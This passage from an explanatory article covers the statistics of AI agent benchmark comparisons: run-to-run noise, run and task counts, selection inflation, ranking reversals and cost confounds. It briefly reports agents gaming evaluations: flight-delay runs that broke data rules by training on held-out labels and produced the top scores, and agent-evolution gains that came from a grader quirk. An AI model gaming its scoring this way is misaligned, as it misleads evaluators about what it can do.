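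However, agents as variable as those on SWE-bench Verified are unlikely to produce the 15-against-5 result. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the *same* agent would disagree on about 112 of the 500 tasks. Two agents that disagree on only 20 tasks would need a standard deviation of about 0.6 points or less. Pairing removes variation due to task difficulty but not variation between runs, so for single runs of typical coding agents it can lower the standard error from 2.9 points to about 2.1 at best.

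Averaging over several runs reduces the noise that remains after pairing. In the 70-against-60 case, the variance of the difference is 5.2 squared points, of which 4.5 would come from run-to-run variation and only 0.7 from the choice of tasks. Wang measured both parts across many benchmarks and found that the run-to-run part is usually larger once the comparison is paired. More runs can reduce that part, which makes them useful for comparing similar agents.

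Wang compares SWE-bench Verified results for two models trained from the same starting point. The difference looked meaningless in an unpaired comparison. Pairing raised the z-score to 1.7, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised it to 3.5. Because the average covers different versions rather than repeated runs of one model, the result applies to a stretch of training, not to a single finished model. It is also weak evidence about the training method, since each model came from only one training run.

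Pairing requires both agents' results on every task, which many papers do not publish. As a rough substitute, Wang suggests using the standard error of one agent's score as the standard error of the paired difference. For A and B that gives 2.1 points, close to the 2.3 in the first row of the table.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A statistical test can miss a real difference. Its power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

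Suppose each agent gets n runs on the same tasks, and each run's score has a standard deviation of s. The average of n runs has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). The difference counts as significant if it exceeds z_a standard errors, where z_a is 1.96 for a 5% test. If the true difference is d, the observed one falls above d about half the time and below it half the time. To exceed the cutoff with 80% probability, d must lie a further z_b = 0.84 standard errors above it:

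d ≥ (z_a + z_b) × s√(2/n).

Solving for n gives

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

The factor 2(z_a + z_b)² is 15.7. With s = 1.5 and d = 2, n is 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. With d = 1, n is 35.3, so each agent needs 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples n. Both figures match Bjarnason and colleagues' table, part of which follows.

| True difference | s = 0.7 | s = 1.5 | s = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
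| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

The smallest numbers are too low because the formula assumes s is known exactly. A team that runs each agent once has no estimate of s. Having to estimate s adds about one run to the larger entries, so 9 becomes 10.

The table applies only to these 500 tasks, because s comes from rerunning the same tasks. Suppose a team follows it, runs A and B nine times each, and again gets averages of 31% and 33%. The standard error from run-to-run variation is now 0.71 points, so B's lead is 2.8 standard errors and B is better on these tasks. To conclude that B is better on similar tasks in general, the team must also include the variance from task sampling. If that variance is 0.7 squared points, as in the 70-against-60 case, the standard error rises to 1.1 points and the lead is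 only 1.8 standard errors, which is within noise.

A small test may not be able to distinguish two agents, even if they differ in a product's daily use. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents paired with different models. It scores them by AUC, a measure of predictive accuracy that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. In 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs per agent, the weaker of two agents using the same model scored higher. Detecting the widest gap between two agents using the same model, an AUC difference of 0.0053, would take about 66 runs of each.

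### How many tasks a decision needs

Miller gives a similar formula for the number of tasks:

N = (z_a + z_b)² (ω² + σ_A²/n + σ_B²/n) / d².

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two agents' within-task variances. The term ω² measures how much B's advantage, averaged over unlimited runs, varies from task to task. It is small if B is slightly better on every task and large if B is much better on some tasks and much worse on others.

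In the 70-against-60 case, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take about 5,100 tasks with one run per agent and 1,100 with ten. Even with unlimited runs it would take about 680, so a 500-task benchmark cannot reach that power for two such agents.

Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. In that example, Miller mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference between two sets of scores. Each set has variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, so the variance of the difference is 1/12, which reduces the number of questions needed to about 730.

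Running a whole benchmark can be expensive, so a team may want to stop once the results so far show which agent is ahead. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used published results to test when stopping early is safe. For each pair of agents, Huang went through the recorded outcomes in many different orders and checked whether a partial run led to the same decision as the full benchmark.

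A partial run left a comparison unresolved unless at least 95% of bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the observed tasks) agreed on the verdict and the observed tasks covered every group, such as every software project, in roughly the right proportions. Huang counted a share of the tasks as sufficient if at most 5% of decisions were wrong in either direction, at most 5% missed a group, and at most 25% of comparisons remained unresolved. The table gives the smallest sufficient share for three decisions about one agent's lead over another.

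| Benchmark | Any lead | More than 5 points | More than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps) | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | Over 95% | 55% | 35% |

Comparisons more often ended without a verdict than with a wrong one. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, error rates were already within the limits, but 94% of comparisons were unresolved. A team that reported only its error rate would have looked very reliable, even though it had resolved few comparisons.

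The 90% figure is probably due largely to the coverage rule. The gaps between agents were no smaller on SWE-bench Verified than on AppWorld, and about 70% of pairs differed by more than 10 points on both. Huang links the late verdicts partly to the need to cover every project. On SWE-bench Lite, when each project was allowed to fall one task short of its quota, 75% of the tasks were enough to detect any lead.

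Coverage rules guard against wrong verdicts from partial runs. On τ-bench, running the cheapest tasks first cut the cost of a quarter-length test to 11.5% of the full benchmark's, but the partial run never covered the domains adequately, and verdicts forced from it were sometimes wrong.

In Huang's analysis, the agent that scores higher on the full benchmark counts as the better one, even if it leads by a single task. If B scored 165 and A scored 155, "B is better" would count as the right answer, although another run might reverse the order. The results therefore show how many tasks a team can skip and still reach the same conclusion as the published results, but not whether the published results identify the better agent.

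### "The gain is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is noise"

People often dismiss small gains with this argument. In full, it goes:

1. Repeated runs of the same agent give scores up to r points apart.
2. B scored d points higher than A, and d is smaller than r.
3. So two equally good agents could have produced this difference by luck.
4. So the difference is luck, and B is no better than A.

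The first premise is true of some r for any agent whose scores vary, but r grows with the number of runs. Single scores from two equal agents differ by more than 2.8 standard deviations 5% of the time. The expected range of ten runs is 3.1 standard deviations, which happens to be close to that cutoff. The expected range of three runs is only 1.7 standard deviations, and single scores from two equal agents differ by more than that 23% of the time.

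Step 3 can fail if the scores are averages. Suppose A and B average 31% and 33% over ten runs each, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A's scores might run from 28.7% to 33.3% and B's from 30.7% to 35.3%. The ranges overlap, and B's 2-point lead is well below the 4.6-point spread of either agent's scores, but the lead is about three times its standard error of 0.67 points. More runs reduce the uncertainty of each average but do not shrink the spread of single-run scores.

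Two agents' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between their averages is significant. If both averages have the same standard error, the difference is significant once it reaches 2.8 times that standard error, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9 times.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a non-significant difference may still be real. If B is truly 2 points better and each agent runs once, the test on these 500 tasks has a power of only 16%, so it would miss this gain 84% of the time. Scores of 31% and 33% are as compatible with a 4-point gain as with no gain, and 2 points remains the best single estimate.

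To show that two agents are about equal, a team has to choose a margin and show that the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside it. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a team needs at least 18 runs of each agent to show that they are within 1 point of each other on these tasks, even if their averages are identical.

Dismissing every small gain can also hide progress. Five successive improvements of 2 points each would take an agent from 31% to 41%. Each step would usually fail a single-run test, but the difference between the first and last versions would be 4.7 standard errors on these tasks. Comparing them is a good check because, if all five gains were luck, the last version would on average score no higher than the first.

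The argument is stronger as a warning about a single published gain based on one run per agent. A careful version would omit step 4, and its conclusion would be that the experiment can't show whether B is better.

### Many comparisons

The opposite mistake is to believe every difference that passes a significance test. A team that tries 20 useless changes, each with a separate test at the 5% level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. Leaderboards have the same problem, because ten agents make 45 pairs to compare.

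The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Holm's method applies the same strict cutoff to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others, so it is never less powerful than Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the differences declared real, so it is better suited to screening many ideas than to announcing one winner.

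The 15-against-5 result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for even two comparisons. For 40 comparisons, the cutoff rises from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors, and the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference with s = 1.5 rises from 9 to 19.

Kotawala applied Bonferroni and Holm corrections to 40 comparisons among five small open models on four question-answering benchmarks. Before correction, 11 comparisons were unresolved, meaning the gap was below 2.8 standard errors. These included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5. Each correction raised the count to 14. The 2.8 threshold is stricter than the usual p < 0.05, so a 0.46-point gap on a benchmark with 10,042 questions counted as unresolved despite a p-value of 0.049. The four benchmarks were much larger than most agent benchmarks, so gaps of 2 to 5 points between agents should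 be harder to establish than these counts suggest.

### Noise floors as thresholds

Instead of testing each result separately, some teams measure a noise floor, the run-to-run standard deviation of a baseline, and ignore changes smaller than some multiple of it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* to evaluate ways of making coding agents cheaper. They ran the baseline three times in each of eight settings, with 100 or 200 tasks each. The standard deviation of the score, s, ranged from 0.87 to 4.00 points.

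They ran most of the modified agents only once and called a change "robust" if it was at least 1.90s. This threshold comes from comparing one new run with the average of three old ones. The difference between them has a standard error of s√(1 + 1/3), or 1.15s. Multiplying that by 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided 5% test, gives 1.90s.

This is much better than comparing two single runs by eye, but three runs are too few to measure s well. Hu and colleagues note that such an estimate is uncertain by about 52%. The coding agent Claude Code scored 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5% on 200 tasks, which gives the lowest s, 0.87 points, and a threshold of 1.65 points. If the true s were twice as large, three runs would still give an estimate this low or lower 22% of the time.

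If s were known exactly, a multiple of 1.90 would be right, and two equal agents would differ by more than the threshold 10% of the time. With s estimated from three runs, they would do so about 24% of the time, and keeping the rate at 10% would take a multiple of 3.4. Hu and colleagues checked that their single-run findings still hold when the noise floors are raised by 50%, equivalent to a multiple of 2.85. Their largest cost reduction, 42%, would pass even the stricter threshold in any of the eight settings, but a 2-point change in Claude Code's score would not.

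A team can estimate the noise floor more precisely from the same three runs by using the results of each task. If tasks succeed or fail independently, the team can estimate the variance on each task and add up the estimates, instead of using only the three total scores. In Wang's simulation of five runs on 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks. The advantage would be smaller on real benchmarks, where many tasks are much easier or harder than that.

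A noise floor measured by rerunning the same tasks doesn't include the error from testing on only a sample of tasks. A change larger than that floor shows a difference on those tasks, but a team that wants to know whether it holds on other tasks also needs the paired standard error.

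## Why reported gains shrink or reverse when runs are repeated

Published gains are too large on average when researchers see the scores before choosing which one to report. Noise alone does not cause this bias, but it makes any single comparison uncertain, so comparing one run of each agent will sometimes put the weaker agent ahead.

### Picking the best score inflates it

If a team runs five equally good versions of an agent once each and reports the highest score, that score will be too high by an average of 1.16 times the run-to-run standard deviation, assuming scores are normally distributed. The 1.16 multiplier depends only on the number of versions.

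| Versions tried | Constant | Inflation if s = 1.5 points | Chance of beating an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the baseline runs once. If the five versions and the baseline are all equally good, the baseline scores highest only one time in six.

If the team reruns the winning version, the 1.7-point gain disappears on average, because it came from luck. This can happen without any cheating, since the five versions could be prompt wordings that the team tried while developing its method.

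When the versions' true scores differ, only part of the gain disappears. If the true scores have a standard deviation of t and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of s, then on average a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's measured lead over the average version is real. With t = 1 and s = 1.5, the best-scoring of ten versions appears 2.8 points better than average but is only 0.9 points better. The team was right to pick it, but the gain it reported was about three times the real one.

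A team that tests a single change can also inflate its result by publishing only if the gain is statistically significant. With s = 1.5 and one run per agent, a true gain of 2 points is significant only when chance raises the observed gain above 4.2 points, so the published gains average 5.3 points.

Luck also tends to inflate the top score on a leaderboard, because first place goes to whichever agent scored highest. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation on SWE-bench Verified, using the results of 173 agents. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random (with repeats), ranked the agents on the draw, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same agent's score on all 500. After scaling for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points, which lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The inflation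 is small for 173 agents because most of them are too far behind to win by luck. On two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, it was 3.1 and 3.9 points.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Each previous record was also selected for being the highest score, and so was somewhat inflated too, which means the small margins don't show that the seven new records were luck. The 0.9-point estimate also applies to a new sample of tasks, so it doesn't show how much scores would fall in a rerun on the same 500 tasks.

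*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of votes against the lower-rated model. Some of the increase could reflect a better model, since the versions may differ in quality. But experiments on the live site showed an advantage even when the submitted models were identical.

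In agent evolution, a program repeatedly proposes new instructions for an agent, tests them, and keeps them if the score goes up. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined this loop on Terminal-Bench. When a selector tested two candidate instructions once each, it picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Over many rounds, the scores rose but the instructions did not get better. Better instructions were available, as the best of 100 candidates beat what luck alone would produce by about 3 points, but the selector did not reliably pick them out.

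### How often the weaker agent wins

Suppose one agent is truly better by d points and each agent runs once. The observed difference has a mean of d and a standard deviation of s√2, and the ranking is wrong if it falls below zero. The probability of that is

Φ(−d / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With n runs of each agent, s√2 becomes s√(2/n). The table assumes s = 1.5.

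| True gap | 1 run each | 3 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 1 point | 32% | 21% | 7% |
| 2 points | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 points | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 5 points | 0.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula uses the true gap between the agents, which can be smaller than the reported gap. If the true gain is 0.5 points but selection has inflated the reported gain to 2, a single rerun of both agents will reverse their order 41% of the time, rather than the 17% expected for a true 2-point gain.

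The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but they sometimes fall into two clusters because the agent either finds the key idea or doesn't. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), coding agents tried to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. The largest gain was 64.4%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on PFDelta, which tests predictions of power flow in electrical grids. Three repeats gave 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. The agent found a better training objective in two of the four runs but not in the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 39.0% in its only run, which is less than Opus gained in two of its runs and more than it gained in the other two.

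Opus's overall lead over Sonnet also depends on that one benchmark. Opus improved the 20 benchmarks by 10.4% on average and Sonnet by 9.6%. Replacing Opus's 64.4% with 47.9%, the mean of its four runs, lowers its average to 9.6% as well. Zhong and colleagues warn readers not to treat these averages as a leaderboard.

The other gains they checked held up. When they repeated Opus's runs on five more benchmarks, none of the results changed by more than about 2 percentage points. A 46.4% gain on Mars-Bench, which came mainly from switching to a stronger base model, was 45.1%, 47.6% and 44.3% in the repeat runs.

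### One task, 584 runs

Four runs can reveal two clusters but are too few to measure how often comparisons go wrong. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka repeated a single task 584 times. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and may run 40 experiments to improve it. The researchers score the program the agent delivers on a million unseen flights. The starting program has an AUC of 0.7148.

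The main experiment combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of one agent was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' averages. These figures leave out runs that broke the task's rules.

When two agents used the same model, the weaker one won 28% to 44% of three-run comparisons. The reversal formula accounts for this range, giving 28% for the widest gap between agents (0.0053) and 44% for the narrowest (0.0015). Separating the best and worst scaffolds on a given model with 80% power would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Even those numbers are optimistic, because the researchers selected the widest gaps after seeing the data.

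A further experiment shows that differences can be detected on this task despite the noise. The researchers moved the same three scaffolds from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 and ran each another 52 times. The average AUC rose by 0.0091, which is 7.1 standard errors.

Yet the smaller model won 28% of single-run comparisons. Averaging about 150 runs per model reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.0013, but single runs still have a standard deviation of about 0.0104. With that standard deviation and the mean difference of 0.0091, the formula gives a 27% chance that the smaller model wins. The formula also works for each scaffold separately.

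| Scaffold | Gain from the larger model | Smaller model wins, formula | Smaller model wins, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.0152 | 15% | 15% |
| Hermes | 0.0067 | 34% | 33% |
| OpenCode | 0.0055 | 34% | 35% |

The two models ran about a day apart through a hosted service, so a change in the service could have contributed to the gain. Such a change is unlikely to explain much of it, because a smaller comparison whose runs overlapped in time found a gain of 0.0075.

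Keeping only the highest-scoring run was most misleading when that run had broken the task's rules. In 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment, the delivered program broke one of the task's two data rules. Five programs trained on labelled flights that the agent was supposed to use only for checking its progress, and five computed features from the batch of flights they were scoring. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Removing all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changes the gaps between the agents' averages. If someone drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the one with the highest score, it would be one of the seven top-scoring rule-breaking runs about a fifth of the time.

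Choosing the best of several attempts is still useful when the aim is to get a good program rather than to make a claim about the agent. When the researchers rejected rule-breaking attempts and kept the best of three, the typical AUC on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081. The gain lasts because the team keeps the program, and retraining it reproduces its score to within about 0.0002. But choosing the best attempt doesn't make a new run of the agent any more likely to produce a program that good.

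When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka retrained the kept programs and tested them on a million flights from the following year, even these programs did worse than their scores suggested.

| | Same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the starting program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Programs worse than the starting one | 0 of 446 | 33 of 446 |
| Gain from the larger model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |
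| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |

Only a third of the average gain remained on the later year's flights. The programs were the same, so run-to-run luck can't explain the drop. The later flights weren't harder for the starting program either, since it scored slightly higher on them. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from the same year as the hidden ones, and much of what they learned probably applied only to that year, although the researchers did not test the cause. The larger model's advantage was still 3.8 standard errors, but by the formula, comparing single runs would now rank the models wrongly about 38% of the time.

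These results all come from one task, and the gaps between agents were unusually small compared with the noise. A benchmark with more tasks and a wider range of agents could give much steadier rankings.

### Rankings that mostly held

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs. The score is the average share of running time saved, and a program that gives wrong results scores zero. Eight agents each took the first version of the benchmark three times.

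| Agent's model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6 | 32.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9 | 29.3 | 32.1 | 29.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.9 | 26.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4 | 22.2 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 20.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3 | 19.9 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Hy3 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 11.8 |

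The first, second and last places never changed. Between any two rounds, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents swapped order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.79 to 0.86 (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 means they are identical). Grok 4.6 traded places with GLM-5.3-Flash, and the agents in fifth to seventh place traded among themselves. Every pair with means less than 3 points apart swapped at least once, and no pair more than 3.5 points apart did.

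Three rounds are too few to treat 3.5 points as a safe margin. The pooled standard deviation between rounds is about 2.4 points, so a true gap of 3.6 points would reverse in about 15% of single-round comparisons and keep the same direction in all three rounds about 61% of the time. A true gap of 6 points would reverse in about 4% of single-round comparisons.

The rankings were steadier than in the flight-delay study mainly because the agents differed more. The best and worst averages were 24 points apart, or ten standard deviations, compared with 0.9 standard deviations among the six flight-delay agents. Averaging over 32 tasks also helped, since the same agent's score on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points between rounds.

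Some of the variation between runs comes from the grading rather than the agent. To measure it, Liu and colleagues regraded finished programs from the newer version of the benchmark without rerunning the agents.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Hy4-Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation when regrading the same programs | 1.45 points | 1.57 points |
| Standard deviation between independent runs | 2.48 points | 4.42 points |
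| Programs whose correctness changed on regrading | 3 of 96 | 7 of 77 |

Squaring the standard deviations suggests that grading accounts for about a third of GPT-6 Astra's variance and an eighth of Hy4-Preview's. These shares are very imprecise because each agent had only three runs. For GPT-6 Astra, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two variances is 0.07 to 3.30, so the data don't establish even that most of its variation comes from the agent.

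Regrading changed the measured speedup of a typical program by about 3%, but ten programs switched between correct and incorrect. Seven of them had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and the other three failed to run on one occasion. A program that saves 80% of the running time loses all 80 points on its task if it fails, so a few such switches can change an agent's average more than many small timing errors.

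The newer version ranks 16 agents after one run each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2%. Even with the larger standard deviation of 4.4 points, a true gap of that size would reverse in less than 1% of reruns. Hy4-Preview and Hy4 scored 45.2% and 45.0%, so a rerun would be about as likely to reverse their order as to keep it.

How often single runs reverse a true gap depends on the size of the gap relative to the run-to-run standard deviation, s. They will reverse it at least 24% of the time if it is smaller than one standard deviation, and less than 2% of the time if it is larger than three. On SWE-bench Verified, where s = 1.5 points, those thresholds are 1.5 and 4.5 points.

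A method can help in one setting and harm in another, so some reversals are not due to noise. Zhao and Li (2026), in *To Optimize or Not to Optimize*, tested 23 published ways of preparing an agent's input, such as rewriting the request or adding retrieved documents. They repeated some tests three times on 30 tasks per setting. In all three repeats with the small model Qwen3-4B, two of the methods raised scores on business workflows and lowered them on ToolTalk, a test of tool use in conversation. On a second conversational benchmark, the same two methods raised scores in some repeats and lowered them in others.

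Three repeats of a method with no real effect would all show a gain or all show a loss a quarter of the time, so agreement for one method is weak evidence. The results with a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, are more convincing because all five methods repeated with it improved performance on the business workflows every time. More runs would settle the cases where a method helps in some runs and hurts in others. Where a method consistently helps on one benchmark and hurts on another, more runs would only confirm that its value depends on the task.

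### How many published gains are false

These studies measure how often a comparison would be wrong given the true gap, not how many published gains are false. That share also depends on how many of the ideas researchers try actually work. Suppose every new method changes the true score by 1 point, up or down, and teams publish whenever a single run of each agent shows a gain. With s = 1.5, 32% of the published gains are really losses if half of the methods are improvements. If only one in five is an improvement, the share rises to 65% with the same noise.

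No one appears to have rerun a representative sample of published agent gains and counted how many failed to replicate. Zeng and colleagues come closest, with a collection of 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the method.

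They then carried out 1,030 runs of seven such methods. When a method was run once and tested once, its score typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points, depending on the benchmark. With that much noise, a method that was truly 3.4 points better than another would score lower in 8% to 28% of single-run comparisons. If four methods were run once each, the best one would get the top score 51% to 73% of the time on three benchmarks, but only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the 171 leads are therefore probably false, but these figures don't show which ones or how many.

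*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models that other teams had trained further to solve competition maths problems. It did not test agents. On AIME 2024, an exam with 30 problems, the small models trained with reinforcement learning scored well below their published results. Their gains over the original model were within the range of that model's scores on repeated runs. Averages vary less than single runs, so that range is too strict a test for a difference between averages, but the paper also reports little or no statistically significant gain from reinforcement learning on models of this kind. Gains from training on worked solutions held up better.

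That result doesn't apply directly to agent benchmarks, most of which have more tasks and less noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between identical runs. With 30 independent problems, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points, so the largest figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations. Even 5 points is more than three times the typical standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified.

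Large gains can also be false because of flaws in the scoring rather than chance, and rerunning the agents under the same scoring reproduces those gains. On some benchmarks, agent evolution raised scores by 10 to 40 points, both in the original papers and when Zeng and colleagues ran the methods themselves. They found that adding a single sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence usually worked because of a quirk in the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

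## Differences in cost, setup and scoring that look like differences in skill

Running agents more often reduces noise but does not remove a fixed advantage that one agent gets from its setup. Suppose agents A and B are equally good, but B scores 3 points higher because it gets more attempts at each task or has a more lenient grader. More runs leave B's average lead at 3 points but shrink its standard error, which makes the false conclusion that B is better look more certain. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lead is 1.4 standard errors after one run of each agent and 4.5 after ten.

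Auditors find such advantages by checking what each agent spent, how its team set up the test and whether the grader was right.

### Retrying raises accuracy

The simplest way to raise a score is to pay for more attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and can use a test to detect success, allowing up to k attempts raises its success rate from p to pass@k. Because the agent stops once it succeeds, it makes pass@k divided by p attempts on average. With p = 0.5 and k = 5, it succeeds 97% of the time and needs an average of 1.9 attempts. The same model almost doubles its score for about twice the cost, with no new method.

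In practice, the test sometimes passes wrong answers. If each attempt has a probability f of producing such an answer, and the agent submits the first answer that passes, its success rate approaches p/(p + f) with unlimited attempts. For p = 0.5 and f = 0.1, that is 83%. Retrying also doesn't help on tasks where the agent makes the same mistake every time.

Within these limits, the gains can be very large. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million.

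A score therefore means little without the cost of reaching it. Researchers often plot accuracy against cost and look for the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats. One agent beats another if it is at least as accurate, costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures of agents. A user who splits tasks between two agents gets the average of their costs and of their accuracies, weighted by the share of tasks each handles, so an agent also drops off the frontier if such a mixture beats it.

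### Simple baselines against published agents

Kapoor and colleagues used this approach to test whether elaborate coding agents were worth their cost. They chose three published agents with high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. LDB finds errors by checking a program step by step as it runs, LATS searches through a tree of alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again.

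The researchers compared these agents with three baselines that have none of this machinery:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times at temperature 0 and stops when the code passes the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then 0.5, so that later attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails the example tests.

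A separate set of tests, which the agent does not see, determines the score. Each agent ran five times.

| Agent | Mean accuracy | Range of five runs | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% | 87.8–90.9% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | 91.4–92.7% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | 92.1–93.9% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | 84.1–85.4% | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | 92.1–94.5% | $6.36 |
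| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | 89.0–92.1% | $2.19 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | 86.0–90.9% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | 82.3–91.5% | $134.50 |

No published agent was significantly more accurate than warming, and LATS cost 55 times as much. LDB led warming by 0.1 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to 1.4 points (using standard deviations estimated from the ranges), so any advantage it has on these problems is small. Retrying did help, since warming scored 3.6 points higher than GPT-4 alone, a gain of about five standard errors.

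GPT-4 alone is not on the frontier, even though no single agent in the table beats it on both cost and accuracy. A user who sends 76% of problems to warming and 24% to escalation pays the same $1.93 as with GPT-4 alone and solves more of them, 91.2%. LDB with GPT-4 would be on a frontier drawn through the average scores, but only because it leads by a sixth of one problem, so its place there is uncertain.

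Many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging for the accuracy of such agents. But none of the papers proposing these methods had tested its agent against retrying, warming or escalation with GPT-4, so they had not established whether the methods were responsible. The experiment does not show that the methods are useless, and Kapoor and colleagues add that they may still help on harder problems than HumanEval's, such as those in SWE-bench.

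### Whether harder tasks are different

Some evidence on harder tasks comes from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), a later project by some of the same researchers. One of its benchmarks, SciCode, has 65 scientific programming problems, and no agent solved more than six. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine model settings with two scaffolds. One scaffold asks the model for a solution, and the other also gives it tools such as a Python interpreter and Wikipedia search.

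The tools made the agents 12 to 66 times as expensive to run but did not clearly raise their scores. The scaffold with tools scored higher in three of the nine settings, lower in four and the same in two. In total, it solved 19 problems in 585 attempts, against 22 for the plain scaffold. With so few successes, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone unnoticed. Two agents reached the top score of 9.2%, o4-mini without tools for $1.74 and o3 with tools for $111.

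On SWE-bench, by contrast, a scaffold built for editing code far outperformed a general one. Retrying is also harder there, because the agent gets no example tests and has to write its own to find out whether a fix works. HAL does not include a retry baseline with the same budget as the elaborate agents, so its results don't show whether planning and reflection beat plain retrying on hard tasks.

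### Costs that depend on the test

The measured cost can also be misleading. Kapoor and colleagues compared two methods on NovelQA, which tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels. One method puts the entire novel into the model's context, and the other looks up a few relevant passages for each question. Their accuracy was 67.8% and 67.9%, respectively, but the full-novel method cost about twice as much ($99.80 against $52.80).

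But NovelQA's format puts all the questions about a novel into one request, so the model processes the text only once. Real readers would mostly ask one question at a time. The full-novel method would then cost $1.12 per question and the lookup method $0.05, making the full-novel method 22 times as expensive instead of twice as expensive.

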